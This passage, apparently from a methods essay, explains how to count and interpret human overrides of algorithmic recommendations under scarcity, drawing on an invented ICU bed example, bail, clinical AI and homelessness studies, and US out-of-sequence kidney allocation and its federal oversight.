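When Dickerson and colleagues further trained models on a small number of human decisions, the models made choices closer to people's and expressed indecision more often, but they still didn't reproduce human uncertainty accurately. This method requires human answers, and a model trained on answers about allocating kidneys may not predict answers about allocating beds.

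For the ward study, models could help a researcher find confusing wording before it starts. They shouldn't replace human observers in the study itself unless the researcher has compared their answers with people's on the same question and the same change in the story. Suppose the machine ranks a smoker below an otherwise identical patient, and the researcher wants to know whether the public would accept this. Simulated observers would mostly rate the ranking as unfair and choose a lottery, while Chan and colleagues' results suggest that most people would give the bed to the non-smoker.

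## Counting and interpreting overrides

A doctor who follows the machine for fear of blame leaves the same record as one who agrees with it, so we can't tell from a count of overrides what doctors think of the advice. An override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of opportunities to override, and on the invented ward there are several ways to define an opportunity.

### Swaps and denominators

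The machine recommends patients 1 to 4, out of twenty, for the four free beds, and the doctor gives patient 4's bed to patient 9. Her override rate is 10% if we count patients (two of twenty), 25% if we count beds (one of four), and 100% if we count lists (one of one).

When the number of beds is fixed and the doctor fills them all, every override is a swap, because she can add a patient only by removing another. If she removes a patient the machine chose and keeps the bed empty for a later arrival, she has overridden the machine without making a swap, and the researcher should count that separately.

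The denominator matters most when a study compares different levels of scarcity, because the number of beds limits how many swaps are possible.

| Beds for 20 patients | Most swaps possible | Highest rate, counting patients | Highest rate, counting beds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 40% | 100% |
| 10 | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 16 | 4 | 40% | 25% |
| 20 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

A researcher who counted patients might find more overrides with ten beds than with four and conclude that milder scarcity makes doctors more independent, when the only change was that more overrides were possible. It is safer to report the number of swaps together with the numbers of patients and beds.

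Swaps also make the decisions dependent on one another. Once the doctor has decided about nineteen patients, the number of beds left determines the twentieth decision. An analysis that treats the twenty decisions as independent counts each swap twice and makes the results look more precise than they are. The whole list is therefore a better unit for statistical tests.

A fixed supply makes overrides easier to interpret in one respect. On a full ward, the beds fix the number of admissions, so a swap always reflects a different choice of patients. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a setting without a fixed supply, where 62 bail judges in an American city could release one defendant without detaining another. Between 2016 and 2020, a points formula recommended releasing or detaining each defendant. Judges overrode 18% of recommendations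 overall, but 54% of those to detain and 12% of those to release. A judge might override because she wants to release more people in general, or because she disagrees about which defendants are risky. To separate these motives, the study compared each judge's decisions with the algorithm's at that judge's own release rate.

### Saving overrides for later

Overrides can also depend on one another over time. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) studies homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers place households in emergency shelter or scarce transitional housing. In its mathematical model, a caseworker has a limited number of overrides to use over a series of decisions.

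In the smallest version, she makes two decisions and can override the machine's recommendation in only one. Suppose that half the time an override would gain nothing, and that the rest of the time it would improve a household's welfare by 10 points on average. An override saved for the second decision is then worth 5 points on average, so she should use it on the first only if it would gain at least 5. If it would gain 4, she should follow the recommendation even though she disagrees with it.

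The model also implies that the override rate depends on how the gains are spread across cases, not on their overall size. Doubling every gain doubles the value of overriding now, but it also doubles the value of waiting. If a few cases offer enormous gains, a caseworker does best to save her overrides for them, so a low override rate doesn't mean that little is at stake.

In the St. Louis records, caseworkers shifted their overrides toward a type of housing when recent departures had freed places in it, and override rates fell when that housing was congested. This fits the model but doesn't establish that caseworkers were budgeting. Overrides also peaked on Mondays and early in the financial year, which staffing schedules could explain. Pokharel and colleagues reconstructed the default rule from the data, so an "override" here is a departure from their reconstruction, not necessarily from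 advice a caseworker saw.

The number of recommendations may also matter. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) simulated bail judges, who faced no scarcity, becoming less responsive as the algorithm recommended detention more often. The simulation assumes this loss of responsiveness rather than proving it, but it shows that the same algorithm can appear less influential simply because it recommends detention more often. Evidence about real decision-makers with few resources is mixed. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that they may stop responding to recommendations when they can no longer act on them, or may rely on them too much because they lack the means to decide independently.

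### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Suppose the ward allocates four beds in each of ten rounds, and someone later establishes who should have had each of the 40 beds. The machine assigned 8 of them to the wrong patients. Two doctors, Anna and Ben, each reviewed all ten lists and made 10 swaps.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps, out of 40 beds | 10 (25%) | 10 (25%) |
| Machine's errors corrected, out of 8 | 6 (75%) | 2 (25%) |
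| Machine's right choices spoiled, out of 32 | 4 (12.5%) | 8 (25%) |
| Beds misplaced after review | 6 | 14 |

Their override rates are identical, but Anna reduced the machine's errors from 8 to 6 and Ben increased them to 14. The correct override rate is the share of the machine's errors that the reviewer corrects, 75% for Anna and 25% for Ben. The mistaken override rate is the share of its right choices that the reviewer spoils, 12.5% for Anna and 25% for Ben. Ben was as likely to override the machine when it was right as when it was wrong, so he would have done equally well by picking beds at random. (The example leaves out swaps that change nothing, such as replacing one wrongly chosen patient with another.)

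Both rates are necessary, since a reviewer who rejected every recommendation would never leave one of the machine's errors in place. The machine's accuracy matters too. If it had misplaced only 4 beds and Anna had kept the same two rates, she would have corrected 3 errors and spoiled 4.5 right choices on average, leaving 5.5 beds misplaced instead of 4. Her overrides would then have done harm even though her judgement was no worse.

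Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm would have done at the same release rate, while the other 10% did better. They also estimate that 69% did worse than random release. On average, the judges' decisions raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points. A judge's override rate was not significantly related to performance, so a court could not have identified the skilled judges from that rate alone.

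The difference seems to come from how judges used information that the formula lacked. In a survey, the more skilled judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less skilled said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. In the court records, less skilled judges also overreacted to an out-of-state address, which was a weak predictor of misconduct.

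### When nobody knows the right answer

Scoring Anna and Ben requires knowing who should have had each bed. Researchers often can't know this, because they see only what happened after the choice that was made.

Angelova and colleagues could deal with this because the court assigned judges to cases almost at random. The defendants whose judges released nearly everyone therefore show how often defendants in general go on to offend, including those whom stricter judges would have detained. A doctor with four beds can't admit nearly everyone, but a researcher could look instead at nights when beds were plentiful, as long as the patients on those nights were similar to those on other nights.

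A panel of experts can also review the cases without seeing what the doctor or the machine chose. If seven of ten experts would have given patient 9 the bed, the researcher can report that 70% of the panel agreed with the doctor's swap. "Agreement with experts" describes this score better than "accuracy", especially if the panel is divided.

Whether an override is right can depend on the principle used to judge it. The default rule in Pokharel and colleagues' model gives priority to the most vulnerable household, but services may also judge caseworkers by how many households stay housed, which favours whoever would benefit most. On the ward, the researcher could score each swap twice, once by need and once by expected benefit. If the doctor's swaps look random on one score and sensible on the other, she is probably pursuing a different goal from the machine's.

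Another approach is to test whether people use information that the machine lacks. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) did this in *Discretion in the Loop*, with advisers at Georgia State University who received an algorithm's warnings about struggling students. The advisers were not allocating a fixed supply of help. At each meeting, they logged which of 20 kinds of help they gave. The researchers then compared students who looked alike in the data an algorithm could use. For five kinds of help, students who received it went on to have different results from those who didn't. The advisers' notes also mentioned things missing from the data, such as money troubles and career goals.

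Passing the test is necessary for expertise but doesn't prove it. If a kind of help worked well and advisers gave it out at random, the students who got it would still have different results from those who didn't. Intensive care beds raise the same problem, because the care itself changes whether a patient survives. Failing the test would still be informative, because if patients whom a doctor swapped in fared just like others with the same machine score, there would be little sign that she knew something the score didn't reflect.

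### What the doctor thought before the advice

If the doctor's final list matches the machine's, she may have changed her mind, or she may have picked the same four patients on her own. The researcher can tell only by asking for her list before she sees the recommendation. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a 2026 review, recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, and counting changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) says the record should also include what the clinician chose instead and what later happened to the patient. It suggests collecting this with one or two clicks, because even ten seconds of form-filling per recommendation is too much in a busy service.

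The override rate can depend heavily on whether it is calculated from all decisions or only those where the person initially disagreed with the machine. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, a 2026 study that did not involve scarce resources, clinicians made 1,300 assessments of ear images before and after seeing an AI's diagnosis. They initially disagreed with the AI in 499 cases and rejected its diagnosis in 104 of them, which is 20.8% of the disagreements but only 8% of all assessments. The final diagnosis was right in 95.9% of the disagreements where clinicians accepted the AI's answer and in 31.7% of those where they rejected it. This suggests that they rejected it too often, although they may have done so on harder images.

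Even the 8% figure is too low, because it leaves out another 33 cases in which clinicians started with the right diagnosis, saw that the AI agreed, and then changed to a wrong one. These are overrides too, but a researcher who looks only at initial disagreements will miss them. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a 2025 study of a condition of the gullet that did not involve scarce resources, found the same odd behaviour more often among experts than non-experts.

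If a study doesn't record people's judgements before they see the advice, a researcher can compare people who see it with people who don't. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 experiment without scarcity, did this by running the AI in the background for some doctors. When the AI was wrong, doctors who saw its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%). Doctors who didn't see it made the same mistake in 19 of 47 (40.4%), presumably because some cases lead both doctors and the AI to the same error, so the first figure alone would overstate reliance on the advice. The difference of 16.5 percentage points was not statistically significant.

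Bail judges' agreement with an algorithm needs the same caution. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI advice to judges, describes the first randomised field trial, which covered 1,891 cases and did not involve scarce resources. Judges followed the recommendations 70% of the time, yet their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who had no recommendations. Many judges may already have agreed with the algorithm. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), which analyses this trial, explains how randomly providing or withholding recommendations lets researchers compare people alone, people with the AI, and the AI alone.

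Asking doctors for a first judgement may make them override the machine more often than they normally would, because a doctor who has written down patient 9's name may feel committed to that choice. A researcher could check for this by asking only half of the doctors for a first list and comparing how often each half departs from the machine's advice.

### How far an estimate moves

An override is all or nothing, but advice can influence a doctor without changing her final choice. Weight of advice measures this influence when people give numerical estimates:

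weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the doctor gives patient 9 a 40% chance of surviving with a bed, the machine estimates 70%, and she revises her estimate to 50%. She has moved 10 of the 30 percentage points toward the machine's estimate, so the weight of advice is 0.33. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it.

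If her first estimate equals the advice, the formula divides by zero and the researcher has to exclude the case. A final estimate of 80% would give a weight of 1.33, and one of 30% would give −0.33. Researchers usually set such values to 1 and 0, but this treats a doctor who moved away from the advice as if she had ignored it. The measure is also unstable when the first estimate is close to the advice. A doctor who moves from 69% to the machine's 70% gets a weight of 1, although she has hardly changed her mind.

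Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues used this measure in *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, the 2023 Vienna triage study. Between December 2021 and June 2022, 32 physicians, 21 of them still in training, each reviewed the real, anonymised records of 59 critically ill patients within four hours. For each patient, they estimated the chance of survival with intensive care, saw the machine's estimate, gave a second estimate, and chose between intensive care and palliative care. The scarcity was imagined. The researchers told the physicians that a pandemic had limited resources, but not how many beds were available. A physician could have admitted all 59 patients, so the study can't be used to count swaps.

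Laxar and colleagues excluded 72 of the 1,888 assessments (3.8%), in which the physician's first estimate already matched the advice. In the rest, the median weight of advice was 0.33, and the typical estimate moved 4 percentage points toward the machine's. But the weight was 0 in 30% of cases and had a median of 0.5 in the others, so physicians tended either to keep their first estimate or to move about halfway toward the machine's. Laxar and colleagues describe the 30% as cases with no change, but some of these physicians may have moved away from the advice, because the researchers set negative weights to 0.

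Physicians believed that two different AI systems were advising them, one with explanations and one without, but both displayed the same number from a medical scoring formula. The median weight was 0.31 with an explanation and 0.35 without, which was not a significant difference. This is weak evidence about the effect of good explanations, because the chart meant to explain the estimate mixed real factors with fictional ones and showed random values. Some physicians questioned the chart.

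Laxar and colleagues had also expected tired physicians to rely more on the machine. Physicians sped up, from a median of 198 seconds on the first patient to 152 on the last, but the weight of advice stayed the same.

After the session, physicians rated how much the software had influenced them. These ratings correlated strongly with their median weight of advice (0.81, where 1 is a perfect correlation), which suggests that weight of advice captures something physicians were aware of. The correlation compares 32 physicians with each other, so it doesn't show that a physician could tell which of the 59 estimates the machine had shifted. The researchers also didn't ask whether physicians felt less responsible, which is different from being influenced.

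A physician may revise a survival estimate without changing the admission decision. Physicians in the study had a 50% chance of admitting a patient when they estimated the chance of survival at about 51%, and a 5% chance when they estimated it at about 30%. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that raising the survival estimate by 4 points would increase the chance of admission from 50% to 64% for the first patient, but only from 5% to 9% for the second. The same weight of advice can therefore produce many overrides among borderline patients and almost none among others.

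### Safe and unsafe advice at the bedside

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested whether physicians reject the recommendations they should reject. Thirty-eight intensive-care physicians in London each treated six simulated patients with sepsis, in a room with a mannequin, working monitors and a researcher playing the nurse. Nothing was scarce and there was no time pressure. Physicians prescribed fluids and a drug that raises blood pressure, saw a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI, and prescribed again.

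The researchers wrote the six recommendations themselves. Four were safe and two were unsafe, with extreme doses of one or both drugs. The best treatment for sepsis is unknown, so independent specialists checked that most clinicians would consider the unsafe doses inappropriate.

Physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones if the machine were about to carry them out. If safe recommendations count as right and unsafe ones as wrong, these are the correct and mistaken override rates. But safe recommendations were twice as common, so by these figures about four in ten of the recommendations physicians would have stopped were safe.

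According to the paper's abstract, 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe recommendations and 29% rejected safe ones. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the 92% includes physicians who asked for a senior colleague's opinion and the 29% doesn't. Physicians asked for one after 36% of the safe recommendations, so the comparable figure for safe advice must be at least 36%. Researchers should decide before a study starts whether a request for help counts as an override, and they should apply the same rule to good and bad advice.

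Other studies have found people much worse at catching errors. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews and which did not involve scarcity, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When a suggestion was wrong, the least experienced gave the right rating only 19.8% of the time and the most experienced 45.5%, compared with about 80% for both when it was right. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which probably built trust. Extreme drug doses are also easier to spot than a slightly wrong rating, and Festor and colleagues' physicians had committed to a dose beforehand. A machine that ranks patients will mostly make plausible errors, such as wrongly placing patient 4 just above patient 9, so an override rate measured on glaring errors is a poor guide to how people will handle its mistakes.

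### Saying and doing

The 83% is a stated intention, because no machine was about to give the drugs. Festor and colleagues also recorded what physicians prescribed, and those results are less reassuring. After unsafe advice, the average dose of the blood-pressure drug shifted by 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. The weight of advice did not differ significantly between the two. A physician could refuse to let the machine give an extreme dose and still move their own prescription partway toward it, which would be a large change. The physicians most influenced by unsafe advice tended to be those who asked for senior help, which might have protected a real patient.

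*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) measured both attitudes and choices more directly, again without scarcity. In 21 written cases, 59 nurses and 9 physicians accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation and rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted it, how transparent it was and how likely they were to act on it. The average rating was about 0.8 points lower for wrong recommendations than for right ones, yet participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and rejected 16.5% of the right ones (112 of 680).

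Lower trust therefore didn't reliably lead to rejection. But the study can't show how often individuals' choices contradicted their ratings, because the analysis combined likelihood of acting with trust and transparency and didn't compare each person's ratings with their choices. Participants answered all these questions on one screen, with the accept-or-reject question first, so some may have adjusted their ratings to match their choice.

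The rejection figures also depend on how the researchers treated missing answers. Half of the participants had 45 seconds per case, and 50 of their decisions went unrecorded. Choudhury and colleagues counted these as rejections. Without them, the rejection rate for correct recommendations falls from 16.5% to 13.2% overall, and from 17.6% to 10.8% in the timed group. Counting missing answers as rejections could by itself make people under time pressure look more willing to override recommendations.

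None of these studies compared stated and actual overrides under a fixed supply, which could widen the gap between them. Most doctors would probably say they would override a machine that had wrongly passed over patient 9, but on the ward they would have to take the bed from a particular person. A survey question should therefore include that person: "Would you give patient 9 the bed that the machine recommends for patient 4?" Researchers could ask doctors this about pairs of patients, have the same doctors allocate beds among similar patients a few weeks later, and count how many of their stated swaps they carry out.

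## Override records from kidney allocation in the United States

Unlike those experiments, organ transplantation in the United States involves a fixed supply, real patients and a national record of who received each organ. About 100,000 people are waiting for an organ, most of them for a kidney, according to KJZZ's *Arizona woman's 3-year wait shows the U.S. organ transplant system's complexity* (2026). A computer lists the candidates for each organ in order of priority, and the people who offer the organ sometimes depart from the list.

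### How a kidney leaves the list

For each donated kidney, a computer ranks the eligible patients in a list called the match run. Yu, Husain and colleagues (2026), in *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort*, explain that the order depends mainly on waiting time, with allowances for children, distance and patients whose immune systems make a match hard to find. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), the national body that sets transplant policy, writes these rules. The computer applies them as written, so the match run is closer to Stanford's points formula than to a model trained on data.

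An organ procurement organization (OPO) recovers organs from donors in its region and offers them to transplant hospitals in the order of the match run. The hospital accepts or declines for the patient whose turn it is, and if it declines, the offer moves to the next patient. Declining is not an override, because the procedure leaves that choice to the hospital's surgeons.

An override occurs when the OPO stops following the list and offers the kidney to a hospital that it expects to say yes. That hospital can then choose any of its own patients, whatever their priority. Two parties therefore share the decision, since the OPO chooses the hospital and the hospital chooses the patient. The OPO can leave the list at any point, and the hospitals it passes over may never learn that a kidney was available. HRSA (2024) asked about another practice, in which an OPO offers an organ to a group of hospitals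 at once and the first to respond gets it. (HRSA, the Health Resources and Services Administration, is the federal agency that oversees the OPTN.)

Organ procurement organizations enter a code for each patient they skip, such as 863, "Offer not made due to expedited placement attempt." Researchers count overrides by looking for these codes higher on the ranked list than the patient who accepted. In an example from Yu and colleagues, hospitals accept a donor's two kidneys at positions 30 and 150, and the first skip code appears at position 100. The kidney accepted at position 30 counts as in sequence, and the one accepted at position 150 counts as out of sequence.

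### From 1% to 18%

The share of organs allocated out of sequence (AOOS) rose from about 1% in 2019 to about 18% in 2024, according to Wilkerson's *AOOS Workgroup Update* (2025). U.S. Digital Corps' *Conducting data-driven oversight to improve efficiency and fairness in the organ transplant* reports that more than 9,000 organs were allocated out of sequence in 2024. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network* gives the share as 19% for 2024 and 15.2% for June 2025.

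Officials have since reported a further fall without giving a percentage. U.S. Digital Corps dates the fall from August 2025, when the government put the rates on a public dashboard. The OPTN board heard in April 2026 that early data showed a reduction since 2025 (OPTN, 2026). The June figure suggests that the fall began before the dashboard existed, although a single month can't be reliably compared with a whole year.

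He, Thomas and Reed (2026), in *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile*, found that the out-of-sequence share for kidneys fell from 20.2% in the year ending in October 2024 to 16.8% in the following year.

### Two kidneys from one donor

Yu and colleagues studied every donor from 2020 to 2024 with at least one kidney transplanted out of sequence, a cohort of 8,544 donors and 15,602 kidneys. Of these kidneys, 11,289 were transplanted out of sequence, and the other 4,313 came from the same donors but went to patients in the normal order. The annual number of out-of-sequence kidneys rose from 328 in 2020 to 4,595 in 2024, when they made up 22.6% of kidney transplants from deceased donors.

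The study's main comparison uses the 4,313 donors with one kidney in each group. The two kidneys share the donor's age, illnesses and cause of death, and the same OPO handles both. They also have the same score on the Kidney Donor Profile Index, which estimates how long a kidney will last. If a hospital accepted one kidney through the normal list, the OPO can't easily argue that the donor's poor condition forced it to place the other outside the list.

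| | In sequence | Out of sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Median position of the patient who received the kidney | 9 | 462 |
| Median hours in cold storage | 19.4 | 24.1 |
| Median distance travelled, nautical miles | 121.8 | 163.7 |
| Right kidneys | 42.3% | 57.7% |
| Recipients with private insurance | 23.0% | 29.1% |
| Recipients with a college degree | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| Transplants before the patient needed dialysis | 10.2% | 17.1% |
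| Median years on dialysis, for the others | 4.7 | 2.7 |

The comparison can't rule out differences between the two kidneys. One may have a cyst, an extra artery or damage from surgery, and the national data don't include such details. The figures for right kidneys suggest that such differences matter. Each pair has one left and one right kidney, so about half of the out-of-sequence kidneys would be right ones if the choice had nothing to do with the organ. Right kidneys usually have a shorter vein, which can make them harder to implant, so hospitals that accept the first kidney may prefer the left.

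Using these pairs also favours those who doubt that OPOs need to leave the list, because the normal process had already placed one kidney from each pair. Pairs like these supplied 38.2% of the out-of-sequence kidneys. Nearly half came from donors whose kidneys both went out of sequence, and the quality of those kidneys did decline. Their median score on the index, where a higher score means a shorter expected life for the kidney, rose from 54 in 2020 to 64 in 2024. The median for the split pairs hardly changed.

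The study found that OPOs now leave the list much earlier. The median position at which they left it went from 393 to 28 in the split pairs and from 466 to 29 among all out-of-sequence kidneys.

| Year | Out-of-sequence kidneys from split pairs | Median position at departure | Median number of hospitals already offered the kidney |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 97 | 393 | 14 |
| 2021 | 323 | 66 | 13 |
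| 2022 | 881 | 46 | 13 |
| 2023 | 1,315 | 27 | 10 |
| 2024 | 1,698 | 28 | 10 |

OPOs leave the list earlier than they did, but the fourteenfold fall in position overstates the change. The number of hospitals fell only from 14 to 10. The two measures differ because one hospital can have many patients on the same match run. Most of the fall in position came in 2021, when the number of hospitals barely changed. In March of that year, new rules replaced local allocation areas with circles of 250 nautical miles, which probably mixed patients from more hospitals near the top of the list. The 2020 figure of 393 is also based on only 97 kidneys and 15 OPOs.

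Position 28 is still early, because researchers commonly call a kidney hard to place only after position 100. When OPOs left the list before position 100, the refusals hospitals had already made were more often about the patient, and less often about the donor or the organ, than when OPOs left it later.

### Rescue or convenience

Supporters of out-of-sequence allocation say it saves organs. A kidney deteriorates in cold storage, and after hundreds of refusals an OPO may have one that nobody will take. *Fixing a Mismatch*, a 2025 article on kidney allocation, calls the proper use of out-of-sequence allocation essential for saving organs at risk. In March 2025, the OPTN similarly described the departures as attempts to reduce waste in a system that can't cope with increasingly complex donors.

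Critics say that passing over patients higher on the list saves effort at those patients' expense. Becker's Hospital Review, citing The New York Times, attributes part of the increase in this practice to clinicians who put favouritism and ease ahead of fairness. DPC (2025), a group led by dialysis and kidney transplant patients, asked the government to find out whether the practice reduces the number of discarded organs.

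The national trend gives the rescue argument little support. OPTN's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)* states that more organs went unused as out-of-sequence allocation increased. But this doesn't refute the argument, because a third factor could explain both increases. OPOs have been recovering more organs from older and sicker donors, whose organs are harder to place. Even more organs might have gone unused if OPOs had kept to the list.

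Comparing OPOs helps a little. The OPTN's defence cites research in which the OPOs that most often allocated kidneys out of sequence also had more low-quality kidneys, as the rescue argument predicts. The evidence on livers goes against that argument. Henson, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of out-of-sequence liver allocation, 2019-2024*, found that OPOs' out-of-sequence shares ranged from 2% to 39%, with no correlation between an OPO's share and how many organs it obtained from its donors.

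The recent fall in out-of-sequence allocation is a more direct test of whether the practice saves many kidneys from being wasted. If it does, waste should rise when the practice becomes less common. But He and colleagues found that hospitals used a larger share of donated kidneys in the year when out-of-sequence allocation fell. For example, use rose from 69.6% to 72.0% for donors without hepatitis C. This is evidence that the practice doesn't save many kidneys, but it is not strong, because the OPTN had changed the kidney quality score in October 2024 and federal oversight had also tightened.

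Yu and colleagues can't settle the question of waste, because their cohort included only transplanted kidneys. After adjusting for differences between recipients, they found that patients who received out-of-sequence kidneys had a 16% lower risk of death and a 13% lower risk of the kidney failing, but neither difference was statistically significant.

Supporters of out-of-sequence allocation can take this result as evidence that OPOs saved good kidneys from going unused, while critics can argue that kidneys this good could have gone to the next patient in line. The adjustment also left out time on dialysis, which was two years shorter for the out-of-sequence group and could have improved its results.

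A smaller study has the same difficulty. In *Recipient Selection and Outcomes After Out‐of‐Sequence Kidney Allocation Since Implementation of Kidney*, Parajuli, Leverson and colleagues (2026) examined 498 transplants at the University of Wisconsin, 89 of them out of sequence. After four years, 90.1% of the out-of-sequence kidneys and 85.2% of the others were still working, a difference that chance could easily explain. But the out-of-sequence kidneys filtered less blood on average during the first year. The hospital had tended to give them to older patients at lower risk of rejection, so the similar kidney survival may partly reflect careful selection of recipients.

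The kidneys' destinations are more informative. In split pairs, 85.7% of the out-of-sequence kidneys went to a different hospital from the one that took the other kidney. An OPO that mainly wanted to find a willing hospital quickly could have started with the one that had just accepted the other kidney. Yu and colleagues therefore regard the figure as evidence against the efficiency argument, though they accept that a hospital that has taken one imperfect kidney may not want to double its risk. The longer time in cold storage is harder to interpret, because delay could be a reason for leaving the list as well as a result of it.

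Some patients lost their place, whatever the OPOs' motives. Part of the gap in waiting time is unavoidable, because the list favours people who have waited longest, so any departure from it will tend to favour people who have waited less. Insurance and education don't affect a patient's place on the list, so those gaps need another explanation. Hospitals that accept offers made out of order may have wealthier patients.

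The need to rescue kidneys that might otherwise go unused is a plausible explanation for many cases where both of a donor's kidneys were allocated out of list order, but a weak one for a kidney that was allocated out of order at position 28 when the donor's other kidney had already been placed in the normal way.

### The federal directive and what followed

On 21 February, HRSA (2025) sent the OPTN a directive citing "potentially widespread non-compliance" with the rules on allocation. It gave the OPTN until 31 March to provide four things:

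- a plan to repair its policies, including an audit of the vague code "other, specify", a ban on offers to groups of hospitals, and a definition of an "offer"
- a plan to make its members comply with the law
- public information about approved experiments with faster placement
- a tool showing how often patients lose access to organs because someone skipped them

The directive also rejected the main legal defence. Federal rules let a transplant hospital give an organ to a different patient if the organ would otherwise go to waste. HRSA said that only hospitals, not OPOs, can use this exception, and only for a particular organ at risk. On that reading, an OPO's override breaches the rules, unlike a doctor's decision to reject advice on the invented ward. The OPTN maintained that some out-of-sequence allocation is consistent with policy.

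The OPTN's reply in March showed that the overrides were hard to count. OPOs have 30 days to complete the record of a match run, so its timestamps don't reliably show when events happened. OPOs also use "other, specify" for purposes unrelated to skipping patients, such as marking someone who had already refused the organ on an earlier match run. HRSA (2025) noted in May that codes of this type had appeared in about 10% of match runs at the start of 2021 and more than 30% a year later. Researchers would miss many overrides if they ignored these codes and count many that never happened if they included them all.

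In June, HRSA (2025) accepted a definition based on the codes that OPOs enter, but warned that OPOs might change their behaviour in ways the definition would not detect. The public dashboard followed in August. In September, the OPTN's data committee received questions, reproduced in OPTN (2025), about offers that the data might still omit because OPOs had made them by phone or text message.

The OPTN then worked on defining an offer. Under a draft presented to its board in January, a valid offer would have to go through the OPTN's computer system, name a specific donor and patient, and carry a time stamp (OPTN, 2026). The OPTN's August agenda listed a presentation of the policy, ahead of a vote to send it for public comment in September (OPTN, 2026).

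Participants at the January meeting also discussed a faster official route for hard-to-place kidneys, with set criteria for entry. If the OPTN adopts it, researchers could compare kidneys that just meet the criteria with those that just miss them. The two groups should be nearly identical, so a lower discard rate among the kidneys that qualify would be much better evidence of rescue than anything available now.

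### When a "yes" becomes a "no"

On 2 December, HRSA (2025) told the OPTN that some of the records were wrong. Mid-America Transplant, an OPO, had described a practice called an open offer, in which a hospital accepts an organ for one patient and then decides to give it to another of its patients, who is listed as a backup. The OPO then typically changes the recorded response for the first patient from "yes" to "no".

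Suppose a hospital accepts a kidney for the patient at position 5 and gives it to its patient at position 40. The edited record shows that patient 5 turned down the kidney. According to Yu and colleagues, one form of open offer also requires hospitals to enter ordinary refusals, instead of skip codes, for everyone down to the patient who gets the organ. Because there is no skip code above position 40, the usual method counts the kidney as allocated in sequence, which hides both the override and the hospital's part in it.

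Other edits could have the opposite effect. HRSA's review of the raw data found refusals that were later changed to skips. If a hospital had really turned down the kidney for patient 12, changing that refusal to a skip could make an ordinary placement look like an override. The review also found acceptances changed to skips and refusals changed to acceptances. The final record keeps only the latest response for each patient, so someone using it can't see that anything changed.

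HRSA didn't say how many entries OPOs had altered, so nobody can tell whether the published rates are too high or too low. Calculating separate rates for correct and mistaken overrides wouldn't help, because both depend on finding the overrides first.

Changes over time are uncertain for the same reason. The kidney rate fell by 3.4 percentage points from 20.2%, and a change in recording alone could explain the whole fall if OPOs had begun recording about one in six out-of-sequence kidneys as ordinary placements. There is no evidence that they did, but they knew that the government was watching the codes, and HRSA had predicted that practice might shift. The raw data seem to preserve earlier responses, so a researcher could count overrides separately from the first and last responses and report both figures.

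### Who answers for a skipped patient

Even an accurate record would be better evidence of conduct than of responsibility. It could show which OPO left the list, how soon it did so and which hospital benefited. These details help show whether people carried out the duties of their roles. An OPO that leaves the list twenty times as often as another with similar donors owes an explanation for the difference.

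Override records rarely explain why a kidney went out of sequence. By 2024, "other" was the reason hospitals had given most often for refusing kidneys before an OPO left the list. Parajuli and colleagues studied 89 out-of-sequence kidneys at their own hospital and had no standard information about why any of them had gone out of sequence. A pattern of overrides can also have either an innocent or a guilty explanation. In November 2024, members of an OPTN committee were concerned about how many organs an OPO had sent out of sequence to a local hospital with which its chief executive had business ties, but the same pattern would appear if that hospital were the one most willing to take difficult organs.

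The records also don't show the pressure OPOs are under. Federal regulators grade OPOs partly on how many of their organs reach a patient, and KJZZ reports that a pending change could close some of the 55 OPOs. The OPOs object that surgeons, not they, decide whether to use an organ. This objection about control bears on how much blame an OPO deserves for turning to a hospital that it knows will accept. In the interview *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?* (Yu, 2026), Joel Adler, a surgeon who worked on the paired-kidney study, called workarounds "almost inevitable" when such pressures conflict with shared goals.

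The records also don't measure blame. HRSA holds OPOs accountable, the OPTN's committee blamed the system, and OPOs point to surgeons, but these are public positions in a dispute that has reached the courts. Patients who were passed over often can't blame anyone because they don't know it happened. Interviews with the coordinators who departed from the list order, and observers' ratings of the same cases, could fill some of these gaps. They would not show how scarcity affects overrides, because no year has had enough kidneys to serve as a comparison.

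## Measuring whether people keep a machine's strategy

An override concerns a single decision, but a machine can also influence later decisions if people adopt the rule behind its advice. On the invented ward, "give the last bed to patient 4" is a recommendation, while "give beds to the patients with the best chance of surviving" is a strategy that a doctor can apply to any number of patients. Weight of advice measures only how far one estimate moved, so researchers can't use it to determine whether a doctor has adopted the strategy.

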